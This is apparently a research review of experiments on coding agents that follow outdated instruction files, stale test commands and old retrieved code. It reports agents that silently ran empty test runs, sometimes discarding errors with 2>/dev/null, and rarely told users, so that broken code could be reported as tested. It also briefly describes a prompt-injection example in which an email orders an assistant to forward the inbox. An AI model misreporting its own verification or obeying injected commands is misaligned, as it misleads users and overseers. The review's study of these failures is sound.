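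The threshold also depends heavily on the 33% figure, which comes from ten particular conventions and reflects what the tested model tends to write without a rule. A model would do better without a file if its habits happened to match the project or if it copied existing code more faithfully. If the figure were 70%, deleting the file would help once three rules in ten were wrong.

Many real instruction files also contain build and test commands, which the agent would lose if the file were deleted. Someone who has noticed that a rule is wrong can correct it with little more effort than deleting it, and in this experiment the correct rule would bring the score to 100%. Deletion makes most sense as a stopgap, when the owner knows the file is badly out of date and has no time to repair it.

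### Why the written rule prevails

Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. The standard might prevail because it carries authority, because it is prose rather than code, or because of when the agent reads it, and their trials do not separate these. Xu and Wu offer an explanation, which has four steps:

1. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, even if all it ever did was record how the code looked at the time.
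2. The harness delivers that line as an instruction. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md into a user message right after the system prompt, with a preamble saying that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI also uses a user message but leaves out the emphatic preamble.
3. The model sees the existing code only if the agent opens a file, and then as tool output.
4. AI companies train models to rank instructions from the user above text that comes from tools. A stale line in the file therefore outranks the current code.

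The ranking in the last step is called the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) introduced it as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model will read. In the paper's example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that treats all text alike may obey. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if it had never seen lower-ranked commands that conflict with higher-ranked ones.

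OpenAI still trains its models this way, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. The last step of the explanation is therefore well supported for the OpenAI model in the experiment, at least as a description of how OpenAI trains its models. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the Anthropic model used in half of the runs, because all the sources Xu and Wu cite for the ranking itself come from OpenAI.

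A bigger problem is that the hierarchy ranks instructions, and a module that uses logging is not an instruction. In another of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a basketball result and the search results include both the score and an injected command. The trained model ignores the command and still reports the score. The training is therefore meant to teach the model to ignore commands in tool output without giving less weight to facts found there, such as which convention the code uses.

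Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy precisely enough to check what it implies here. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the ranking from the system message, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i. The set of acceptable responses then shrinks step by step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

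In words, the model obeys a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Now take a user message that includes the line "Use print() for progress messages" and a tool output that contains a module with logging. After the user step, only responses with `print` remain. What happens at the tool step depends on how one reads the code:

- If the code contains no instruction, it rules nothing out. The responses with `print` remain.
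- If the code counts as an instruction to write logging, no response satisfies both. The model drops the lower-ranked instruction, and again the responses with `print` remain.

The definition predicts `print` in both cases, which matches the experiment, but only the second case uses the ranking. In the first, the result would be the same even if tool output ranked highest, because there would still be only one instruction about messages. Xu and Wu's results can't show which case describes what the models do.

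The published training data also consists of conflicting instructions. Each task in IH-Challenge pairs a higher-ranked instruction, such as to answer only yes or no, with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break it. Guo and colleagues trained one model, GPT-5-Mini, on these tasks, so Xu and Wu overstate the result when they write that the dataset strengthens the ordering in current models. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) surveys several other training sets, which are also built on conflicting instructions or requests. A model might generalise from such data to a conflict between a rule and existing code, but neither Xu and Wu nor these sources test whether it does.

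OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, complicates the explanation further. As Xu and Wu write, it gives tool output no authority by default. But it also says that when a user requests a feature, the model should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even if it reads them through a tool. It adds that an instruction does not apply if the model suspects it "to be mistaken", and that models should try to detect conflicts nobody has pointed out. An agent that followed all of this would have grounds to question a line that every module contradicts, and would be unlikely to rewrite nine files without explaining why. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully behave as described.

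The experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues are the best evidence against the idea that the outcome depends on how instructions reach the agent. Harnesses load AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically, but `STYLE.md` was an ordinary workspace file that the agent had to open, just as it opened the code. The agent therefore received both the written standard and the conflicting code as tool output, and it still followed the standard in every trial. This result does not fit well with the explanation from Xu and Wu, which they suggest answers the question that Mohammadi and colleagues left open.

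The argument still partly holds if the standard counted as an instruction. It might have, because the tasks told the agents to reread it, and under OpenAI's rules an instruction can lend its authority to a document. But in that case, the type of message the document arrives in matters less than whether somebody told the agent to use it.

The trials with no standard support this too. If agents disregarded the existing code only because a higher-ranked rule overrode it, they should have copied the code once the rule was gone, but they did so in only a third of decisions. Existing code must be a weak guide partly for another reason, perhaps just that an example is more ambiguous than a written rule. Logging in a module, for instance, might reflect a firm convention or one programmer's taste.

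Before reporting their results, Xu and Wu predicted from their explanation that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the extra sentence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions came true. But a simpler hypothesis, that agents follow the most explicit statement on the matter, predicts the same two results. It also accounts for the `STYLE.md` case, which the original explanation does not easily account for.

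The extra sentence worked even though the stale line came after it, since both harnesses put the user-level file before the project's file in the same message. OpenAI's rule is that the later of two conflicting instructions prevails if they have equal rank. Either explanation fits this result, but if agents had simply obeyed whichever text came last, the sentence would have failed. They seem to have treated it as a rule about how to read the project's file, rather than as an instruction that competed with any line in it.

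The two studies establish that an explicit written rule overrides the example of the existing code, even if the agent has noticed the contradiction, and that an explicit statement of precedence can reverse this. They don't establish whether training on the instruction hierarchy is the cause. Researchers could test this by putting the same stale line in a README that nobody tells the agent to read, or by pasting the existing code into the user's message. If how the text reaches the agent matters, the first change should weaken the stale line's effect. If only explicit wording matters, neither change should make much difference. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5-Mini before and after hierarchy training, and a similar comparison on projects like Xu and Wu's would be a more direct test.

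## A test command, a file location and a procedure that no longer hold

An agent that follows an outdated convention writes outdated code, which a reviewer can spot by reading it. An outdated path or command causes trouble earlier, while the agent is still working. When the folder is missing or the command fails, the agent looks for another way, and its finished patch may be identical to one from an agent that never had the problem.

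Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, recorded each tool call in such detours. They took three outdated lines from real instruction files and had agents fix 22 bugs in the same repositories, over 732 runs.

### Three lines that survived a move

The researchers searched GitHub for active repositories with an instruction file in the top folder. A script extracted every path from a sample of these files and flagged those that had once existed but no longer did. Claude and Codex then judged whether each flagged line still presented the path as current, and the researchers checked the remaining candidates against each repository's history.

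To qualify, a line had to ask the agent to do something observable, in a project with a working test suite. The path also had to have moved rather than disappeared, since otherwise no corrected version of the line could exist. Three lines qualified:

- A test command in pyflow, a framework for analysing Python programs. AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the way to run the tests for IFDS, a method of tracing how data flows through a program. On July 14, 2026, the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`.
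- A code location in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. The instruction files place the predictor interface in `python/cog/base_predictor.py`. The interface has since moved to `predictor.py`, and the old file disappeared in February 2026.
- A procedure in aghub, a Rust project. CLAUDE.md lists the steps for adding an agent to the program and puts the new code in `crates/core/src/agents/`. That folder moved to a separate package in March 2026, and another instruction file in the repository already gives the new location.

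After the moves, maintainers edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times and left the stale line in place each time. This fits the finding by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues that maintainers add to such files in small steps and seldom delete anything.

Each task ran with three versions of the instruction files, which differed only in their mentions of the old path:

- Stale against corrected shows what the wrong path costs, because everything else in the file is the same.
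- Corrected against removed shows whether the agent needs the line at all.
- Stale against removed shows whether deleting the line is enough, or whether agents go to the old path anyway.

Unlike the earlier comparisons of a whole file with no file, this design isolates the effect of a single stale line.

Most of the bugs were small defects the researchers had planted, and the repository's own tests caught all of them. The agent's prompt contained only a bug report. Half of the reports named the faulty function, and the other half described only the general area, as in "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong". Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on every task in Claude Code, five times per version of the file (seven times for cog). A bug counted as fixed if the original tests passed on the agent's final code.

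### The task decided whether the line mattered

The main measure was whether the agent ran, read or wrote anything at the old path:

| Case | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

All three stale instructions were in the agent's context from the start of every run, but only some tasks gave the agent a reason to use one.

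In pyflow, every bug was in the IFDS code, so agents ended every fix by running the IFDS tests. AGENTS.md contained a test command, which Sonnet copied in full in 35 of its 40 runs.

In cog, agents had the right file within two calls and never needed to look up its location. A report that named the faulty function also named its file. With a vaguer report, the agent found the file by listing the package or running the tests. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to know whether a stale line distracts an agent working right beside the old path. It doesn't seem to, but the result does not show that outdated locations are harmless in general. A fairer test of that would ask for a change to the predictor interface without naming its file.

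The aghub runs are the most informative because the effect of the stale line in the instruction file depended on how specific the user's report was. When the report described only the area, Haiku went to the old folder in 20 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the function and its current module, Haiku searched for the function by name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still followed the stale line over the correct information in the report and searched inside the old folder in 12 of 20.

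Each aghub bug came with only one kind of report, so some of the difference could come from the bugs themselves. The count also depends on the researchers' detection script, which at first missed relative paths that an agent used after changing directory. Fixing this changed the result for 19 of Sonnet's aghub runs.

The procedure explains how to add an agent to aghub, but none of the aghub tasks involved doing that. The coding agents used one of its steps to find existing code, so an outdated instruction for one job can misdirect work on another. The experiment did not test the procedure in its intended use, where the result might be worse. An agent that looks for code in a missing folder finds out that the folder is missing, but an agent that writes a new file there may recreate the folder and carry the mistake into the code.

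The agents rarely indicated where the old path came from. Of the 133 runs that used it, only two mentioned the instruction file beforehand, and none opened the file, since Claude Code had already loaded it. A developer reading one of these sessions would see the agent go to the wrong folder but usually couldn't tell why.

The difference between stale and corrected lines is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for Haiku and 2 × 10⁻³³ for Sonnet), but those figures apply only to these 22 tasks. The study tested just three lines, each in a different repository and with a different kind of task, so it offers limited evidence about which outdated lines agents follow. Mehtiyev and colleagues therefore treat the idea that the task matters more than the line as a hypothesis for larger studies.

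### A test run that tested nothing

In the pyflow run that the researchers describe in most detail, they had negated one condition in the code, which made one test fail. With the stale line in AGENTS.md, Sonnet took six tool calls:

1. It searched for the relevant code.
2. It read the file.
3. It corrected the condition, which fixed the bug.
4. It ran the documented test command and piped the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last few lines. The folder `tests/ifds` no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests. Claude Code recorded the call as successful.
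5. It made another attempt at running the tests, which did not settle the matter.
6. Its third attempt ran the tests and confirmed the fix.

With the corrected line, Sonnet made the same search, read and edit calls but needed only one test call, for a total of four. With the line removed, it needed two test calls. The researchers chose the task whose runs varied least, and for each version they chose a run of median length, so the example is tidier than most of the data.

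The misleading result in step 4 comes from how the shell handles exit codes. Every command returns a number when it finishes, with 0 for success and anything else for failure. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, pytest returns 0 only if it found tests and they all passed. It returns 4 if the command itself was wrong and 5 if it found no tests, so the empty run did return a failure code. But the agent ran something like

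`pytest tests/ifds | tail`

and GNU's *Pipelines*, part of the manual for the Bash shell, explains that a chain of commands returns the exit code of the last one. Here that was `tail`, which had successfully printed a few lines. The shell therefore returned 0, and the harness had no error to flag.

Every agent that ran the stale command in these runs piped the output through `tail` or the similar program `head`, presumably because the full output of a large test suite would fill its context. In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one call using the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error.

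In all 40 Sonnet runs, the first such call at least printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku also discarded the error message in 16 of the 38 runs where it used the old path, by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command.

An empty test run is most dangerous right after an edit, when the agent is deciding whether the fix works. The first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected line. When the bug report described only the area, Sonnet ran the stale command early, to reproduce the bug. When the report named the function, Sonnet usually made the fix first and ran the command afterwards.

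Sonnet recovered every time by reading the output and trying again. Haiku ended two of its 38 runs without running tests from another location. Neither result is much evidence about harder tasks, because these bugs were so small that the first fix was nearly always right and a missing check did no damage. On a task where the first attempt is often wrong, an agent that mistook an empty test run for a pass would hand over broken code and report that it had tested it.

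The agent might not notice such a mistake during later work either. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build features in several stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code and without outside feedback. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The study was not about stale commands, but it suggests that an agent may not go back and find an error that an empty test run missed.

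Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several safeguards but did not test them. One is to turn on the shell's `pipefail` option. According to GNU, a pipeline then returns the code of the last command that failed, or 0 if all succeeded. The stale pyflow command would then have returned pytest's failure code even with the pipe to `tail`.

The researchers add that `pipefail` doesn't help when the agent hides the error. That seems too pessimistic about `2>/dev/null`, which discards the message but doesn't change the exit code. The harness would still flag the call as failed, and the agent just wouldn't see why. A project can also defeat the safeguard by installing a plugin that pytest points users to, which changes the exit code for runs without tests.

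A prompt can also tell the agent that an empty test run is a failure. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), one agent installs a project so that its tests can run. Its prompt defines "4 failed, 128 passed" as a complete success, because the tests ran, and "no tests ran" as unfinished work. An agent that is fixing a bug needs a stricter rule about failing tests but could use the same rule about empty runs.

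Researchers who evaluate agents can make the same mistake as the agents if they count every test command as a check. They would then record a fix as verified because the agent ran the stale pyflow command. Wang and colleagues avoid this by recording "collected no tests" as a separate result from passed and failed.

### Two more tool calls and the same patch

The table shows the typical number of tool calls per run, calculated as the median for each task and then averaged over the tasks in each case:

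| Model and case | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, test command | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet, code location | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Sonnet, procedure | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Haiku, test command | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, code location | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Haiku, procedure | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

The top row shows the clearest difference. Sonnet made two more calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third, and its median number of calls was higher in seven of the eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and the researchers label the result exploratory. It is a plausible estimate from one model on one line.

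Haiku made fewer calls with the stale test command than with the corrected one, but the difference is probably noise. Its runs varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from 18 fewer calls per task to 9 more. Haiku used the old path about as often as Sonnet did, so the path probably caused it some extra work, but the experiment couldn't measure that.

In aghub, the stale line added about two calls for each model when the bug report described only the area, and almost none when the report named the function. Sonnet still entered the old folder in most of the runs where the function was named, but this added few calls because it already knew what it was looking for.

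The stale lines had no detectable effect on whether agents fixed the bug. Agents succeeded in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with the line removed. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical patches, so reviewing the code would not have revealed which agents had the stale line.

Agents succeeded about 99% of the time under every version, though, so the tasks were too easy for a stale line to cause many failures. The bugs were simple, the 30-minute time limit was generous, and agents had a working test suite to find. The experiment shows that a stale line can waste effort without affecting the result, but it doesn't show that the same would be true on tasks that agents often fail.

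### A one-line repair against a recurring cost

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a stale line as a debt. The principal is the effort of correcting it, and the interest is the extra work in each session that runs into it. The total interest is

N × p × c,

where N is the number of sessions, p is the share of them that reach the line and c is the extra cost each time. The experiment estimates c, at about two tool calls for Sonnet on the pyflow command. It says little about p, because the researchers chose bugs for which the agent would need the IFDS tests. In everyday work on pyflow, many sessions will have nothing to do with that part of the code.

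Suppose a team runs 1,000 agent sessions a year. If 10% of them change the IFDS code, the stale command wastes about 200 tool calls. If the stale command were the one for the whole test suite, nearly every session would run it and the waste would approach 2,000 calls.

The stale command costs little extra money. Sonnet's runs used about 195,000 tokens with the stale command and 152,000 with the corrected one. The difference of 43,000 is not statistically significant, but it is plausible. Runs with the corrected command used about 26,000 tokens per call, mostly because the harness resends the whole conversation with each call, so two more calls should add roughly the observed difference.

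Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, which the model has recently processed. One encounter with the stale line would cost just under one cent if all 43,000 tokens were cached, and nearly nine cents if none were. The true cost is probably closer to one cent, since the harness mostly resends earlier input.

Correcting the line would cost $5 if it took a developer five minutes at $60 an hour. The correction would pay for itself after roughly 60 encounters at the high estimate and nearly 600 at the low one. If tokens were the only concern, a team could reasonably leave a rarely used line alone. But the pyflow command also led nearly half of Sonnet's runs to check a fix with a test run that tested nothing, which is a better reason to correct it.

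The calculation changes if an agent makes the repair. By the time it has fixed the bug, it has usually found the new path, and correcting the line would take perhaps one or two more calls. The correction would save two calls the next time a session reached the line, enough to make up for the calls spent on it, but no agent in the experiment made the correction.

### Agents recovered and left the file alone

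Agents used a stale path in 133 runs. In 130 of these (98%), they then ran the tests from another location or worked in the folder's current location. They needed a median of two calls after the first wrong one. In 98 of the 130 runs, the agent searched the repository first, and in the other 32 it went directly to the right place.

The selection of cases helped the agent, because all three paths had moved and a search could find the new ones. If a line names a script that the team deleted without replacing, the agent may search much longer because there is nothing to find.

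The agents were much less reliable at telling the user. Only 21 of the 133 final replies (16%) mentioned the mismatch between the instruction file and the repository:

- Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 pyflow runs whose report named the function, and in none of the 20 whose report described only the area.
- Haiku mentioned it in 3 of its 38 pyflow runs.
- In aghub, one of the 55 replies described the old layout.

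Sonnet's sharp split again matches when the problem came up. It mentioned the missing folder when the stale command had interfered with checking its fix, but not when the problem had come up earlier, while it was reproducing the bug. An agent's final reply usually explains how it tested the change, so a problem with the test fits there more naturally than a wrong turn from the start of the session.

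In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated conventions, the same model mentioned the conflict in nearly every final reply, compared with 17 of 71 here. One likely reason is that a conflict over conventions is still visible in the code the agent hands over, whereas a wrong path has no further effect once the agent finds the right one. But the next session will load the same wrong path, so the maintainer needs to know about it just as much.

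None of the 21 replies suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku did point out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md in its final reply, often adding that it had left the file alone because it wasn't part of the bug.

That restraint is defensible, because the user had asked for a bug fix and many developers would be annoyed to find unrelated edits in the patch. As a compromise, Mehtiyev and colleagues propose that an agent that works around a missing path should say so in its final reply and offer the one-line correction, which the maintainer can accept or decline. Nobody has tested how reliably agents would follow such an instruction, but agents did follow a similar one about reporting inconsistent conventions.

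### Correcting the line or deleting it

Deleting a stale line is easier than correcting it because the maintainer doesn't have to find out where the code went. In pyflow, deletion kept agents away from the old folder almost as well as correction did, and they used the folder in only one of 80 runs. But without the line, Sonnet had to find a working test command for itself and made 7.8 calls per run, no fewer than when the line was stale. It needed 5.8 calls with the corrected line, though this comparison is again exploratory.

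In aghub, deletion worked less well. Agents went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs although no file mentioned it any more. All 20 were among the 40 runs in which the report described only the area. The agents had reasonably guessed from the structure of the code that the main package would contain a folder called `agents`, as it had until March.

The stale line sent agents to the old folder in 39 of those 40 runs. Deleting it removed only about half of the problem, while correcting it removed the problem entirely. When a project's current layout is less obvious than its old one, agents need a line giving the current locations, because without it they have to guess.

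Correcting an outdated path is the best option, and deleting it is a reasonable second. The same was true of conventions in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, but paths are much easier to check. A script can check whether a path exists without anyone deciding whether the instruction file or the code reflects what the team wants. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that a harness could run this check whenever it loads an instruction file. Somebody would still have to review the results, since Ghimire and Damian found that many missing paths are not errors.

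All of these runs used two models from one company in one harness. Piping test output through `tail`, which hid the failure in pyflow, could be less common in other agents, and another harness might turn on `pipefail` or display exit codes differently. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that maintainers with little time first check the commands that agents use to verify every fix. That advice doesn't depend much on the model or harness. A maintainer can run the documented test command once, without `tail`, and see how many tests it runs.

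## Code snippets retrieved from an earlier commit

An outdated copy of a function contains no sign that it is outdated, whereas trying an outdated path usually produces an error message, even if the agent doesn't always see it. Suppose a search tool returns a function as it stood before yesterday's commit (a saved set of changes). The snippet is real code from the right project, and nothing in it shows that the function now takes different arguments.

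*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do with a snippet retrieved from an earlier commit. The study is small and its models could not open the current file, but it appears to be the only experiment that varies just the age of the retrieved code.

### How a search can return old code

An agent that needs a function from another file can search the files on disk or, if its harness has one, query a retrieval index. Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, describe the index in SuperCoder, an open-source coding agent:

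1. A parser reads each source file and finds the definitions and the calls between them.
2. The software cuts the code into chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It stores the result in three forms: embeddings for search by meaning, identifiers for search by exact word, and a graph of which function calls which.
4. When the agent sends a query, the software ranks the chunks and returns the best ones, each with a file path and a snippet.

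Some products update the index quickly, so it lags only briefly behind the repository. According to GitHub, the index behind its Copilot agent typically includes the latest changes within seconds of the start of a new conversation. But old code can still get through in several ways:

- The index may describe a different copy of the project. According to VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, GitHub itself indexes the GitHub repositories that a developer has open in the editor. An index of GitHub's copy can't by itself include edits that exist only on the developer's machine.
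- Two agents may start from the same commit and make different edits. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a check of the commit alone could then approve a snippet that is out of date for both.
- A cache may outlast the update. If the software stores search results under the search text alone, a repeated query can return the old result after the index has changed.
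- Automatic updating may not be enough. Kiro, a code editor from Amazon, advises users to force a complete re-index if its code suggestions seem outdated. Cursor's *Codebase indexing* describes a similar command, which rebuilds the index from scratch.

A single search result can also combine old and new code. In *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, Shi (2026) renamed a function in a Go project, updated its caller, and queried three code-search tools before their indexes had caught up. In all 30 trials, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp returned the caller's new source code with a record that it called the function by its old name, a combination that had never existed in the project. Shi's own tool, Codetrip, returned no mixed results because it withholds new source code until the rest of its index has caught up.

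How long the problem lasts depends on the tool. In an experiment with a version of Codetrip that lacked this safeguard, one mixed answer appeared less than a millisecond after the edit, and a fully current answer was available within 0.75 seconds. Most agents would take longer than that to write their next query. In Shi's setup, codebase-memory-mcp did not update itself, so its old call records would have stayed until someone re-indexed the project.

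Shi argues that a mixed answer is worse than a completely old one because the new parts make it look current. An agent might conclude that a call is broken and try to repair it. This is plausible, but Shi tested only the search tools, not what an agent does with their answers.

### Seventeen functions, one commit out of date

Weng and colleagues searched the recent history of five Python libraries (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich) for changes to a function's signature, the line that gives its name and arguments. They found 31 candidates, kept 19 after review, and then dropped two more because one of the models failed on them even with the current code. The number of arguments changed by one in 13 of the remaining 17, and by two or three in the other four.

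For each function, the researchers took an old snippet from the commit just before the change and a current snippet from the commit that made it. They gave each model the same small programming task under five conditions:

- only the current snippet
- only the old snippet
- no snippet
- both snippets, with the current one first
- both snippets, with the old one first.

The prompts contained no dates, commit numbers or file paths for the snippets, which had neutral labels such as `ctx-sig-001-a`. After an audit revealed that the labels in an earlier run hinted at which condition a snippet belonged to, the researchers discarded that run and repeated the experiment. The hints don't seem to have helped the models much. When given only the old snippet, the two models together used the old form in 28 of 34 outputs in each run.

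One trial used the function `_nullpager` from Click, a library for command-line programs. The function prints text without formatting. Its old version took three arguments (`stream`, `generator` and `color`), and the new one takes only `stream` and `color`.

1. The prompt gave the first line of a new function, `invoke_target(stream, color, generator)`, and asked the model to complete it by calling the helper in the retrieved context.
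2. In the old-snippet condition, the retrieved context was the three-argument version of `_nullpager`.
3. A model that followed the snippet would write `_nullpager(stream, generator, color)`. The current version accepts only two arguments, so Python would reject that call.
4. A script compared the output with two text patterns, one for each version, and recorded whether it matched the old call, the current call or neither.

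The main measure is the stale-reference rate:

stale-reference rate = outputs that call the function in its old form ÷ all outputs.

The two models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in code, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. With one snippet or none, they produced the following numbers of calls:

| Snippet in the prompt | Model | Old call | Current call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
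| Current only | Qwen | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Current only | gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Old only | Qwen | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Old only | gpt-4.1-mini | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| None | Qwen | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| None | gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 1 | 16 |

Replacing the current snippet with the old one raised the stale-reference rate from zero to 88.2% for Qwen and 76.5% for gpt-4.1-mini. These increases are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 17 functions (p = 0.00006 and 0.0002). The two models mostly failed on the same functions, and both produced an old call for 12 of the 17.

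Qwen scored perfectly with the current snippet partly because the researchers had dropped the two functions on which it failed. With those included, Qwen still used the old form for 15 of 19 functions (78.9%).

### Misdirection or missing information

Measured only by correct answers, an old snippet was about as bad as no snippet. Each model got at most one function right with an old snippet and one right with no snippet.

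When models were given the old snippet, most of their outputs contained a specific call that had been correct one commit earlier. With no snippet, almost all outputs matched neither version. If the old snippet had simply lacked the information the models needed, the two sets of outputs should have looked alike, so Weng and colleagues describe it as misleading rather than merely unhelpful.

The no-snippet condition is a weak baseline. In the published example, the task refers to "the repository helper shown in the retrieved context" but never names it, so a model without the snippet could hardly write an old call to it. The one function both models got right without a snippet was `Session.get` in Requests, which is common enough that they had probably learned it in training.

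The simplest explanation for these results is that the models copied the snippet they were given. Weng and colleagues also argue that the models weren't just copying whatever they saw, because the current snippet never produced an old call, but a model that copied every snippet would produce the same result. Copying was reasonable here, since the prompt told the models to treat the retrieved code as evidence about the project and gave them nothing to check it against. The experiment is better evidence that these models had no independent protection against an old snippet than that they chose poorly between sources.

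An old snippet is likely to do more harm in a real session than the equal scores suggest, because an agent that finds a plausible signature can write the call and move on, while one that finds nothing has a reason to keep looking. Jarmak similarly argues that retrieval turned the models' uncertainty into a specific but incompatible call.

### When both versions are in the prompt

Adding the current snippet to the old one removed most of the old calls. The stale-reference rate fell from 88.2% to 23.5% (4 of 17) for Qwen and from 76.5% to 29.4% (5 of 17) for gpt-4.1-mini. The order of the two snippets did not change either model's rate.

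Snippet order had no visible effect on gpt-4.1-mini, which produced old calls for the same five functions in both orders. For Qwen, order changed which functions produced old calls but not how many. Two did so in both orders, two only when the current snippet came first, and two only when the old snippet came first.

Weng and colleagues conclude that whether the search retrieves the current code matters and that the ranking of the results does not. The evidence for the first claim is good, but a sample of 17 functions could reveal only a very large effect of ranking. To produce a statistically significant difference, reordering the results would have had to change the outcome for at least six functions in the same direction, a shift of 35 percentage points.

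The models usually avoided the old version, even though the prompts hid which one was current. A model choosing at random would have used the old version about half the time. The tasks may have contained a clue. In the Click example, `invoke_target` receives every value that either version of `_nullpager` needs. If the other tasks were similar, the version with more arguments would seem to fit better because it uses every value. That was usually the newer version, since most of the changes added an argument.

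`_nullpager` is an exception because its old version is the longer one. It is also one of the two functions for which Qwen wrote the old call in both orders. This fits the explanation, but one example is weak evidence. If the explanation is right, the models would avoid the old version less often when the task gives no such clue.

### Some of the old calls may still work

The researchers sorted the 28 old calls from the old-snippet condition by hand:

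- In 22, the model left out an argument that the new signature had added.
- In five, it kept an argument that the new signature had removed, as with `_nullpager`.
- In one, Qwen wrote its own version of the helper with the old signature before calling it.

The paper's example of the first type is `chop_cells`, a function in Rich that splits text into lines of a given width. The old version takes two arguments, `text` and `width`, and the new one adds `unicode_version`. With only the old snippet, the model wrote a two-argument call, which the script recorded as a stale reference.

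But in Rich's published code, `unicode_version` has a default value, so a call with two arguments still runs. The "stale" call was therefore valid, unless the commit in the sample differed from the published version. Weng and colleagues describe the added arguments in this group as required, but that doesn't seem true of this example.

Some of the other 21 calls may also run, depending on how many of the new arguments have defaults. Library maintainers often give new arguments defaults so that old calls keep working. The five calls with a removed argument would normally fail, since Python rejects arguments that a function doesn't accept.

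The study matched text patterns and did not run the code, so it could not establish how much of the code was broken. The patterns can also miss a valid call written in an unexpected form, which the researchers suspect happened with one HTTPX function. The stale-reference rate is therefore a good measure of whether a model followed the old snippet, but it probably overstates how much broken code resulted.

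### Naming the intended version in the task

The researchers hid all clues about freshness because of two earlier pilot studies. The pilots gave models snippets from a different version of a library or from a different library, and the task often named the library or function the user wanted. Strong models treated the retrieved code as advice and followed the task. The paper gives no figures for the pilots, so it is unclear how reliable this was.

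If this finding holds up, a developer who knows that a function has just changed could prevent the mistake by including its new form in the request. Usually the developer won't know about the change or won't think to mention it, so the protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as a label showing each snippet's commit, which Weng and colleagues suggest but did not test.

An agent that prefers recent code can still choose code that is wrong for the version it is working on. In *When Relevant Code Is Wrong*, Assunção and Periyathambi (2026) built a small shopping application with an older and a newer way of fetching a merchant's trust score. The US version used the newer way, while the European version had switched to it and then returned to the older one. When they ran a text search for six programming tasks, on average only half of the results applied to the version in question.

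Limiting the search to the last 180 days reduced the number of inapplicable results from 16 to 6, but it also removed more than half of the applicable ones. For the European task, all four remaining results were wrong because the code in use there was the older code. The example shows that the newest code can be the wrong code to follow, though it is artificial and the researchers measured only which results a search returned, not what an agent wrote.

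### What nobody has tested with current agents

The results from Weng and colleagues are too limited to predict how often a current agent would make this mistake. With 17 functions, the 95% interval for the old-snippet condition runs from about 66% to 97% for Qwen and from 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. All the changes were to signatures in well-maintained Python libraries, so the study doesn't cover renamed, moved or deleted functions, or functions whose behaviour changed while the signature stayed the same. Both models are small and much weaker than those people now use for coding.

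Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current model, or with an agent that can open the live file. In an August 2026 review of 164 scholarly works, Jarmak named Weng and colleagues' study as the only research that supports checking whether retrieved code is current. Three months later, Shi's list of future work still included experiments in which an agent edits code and then queries the index.

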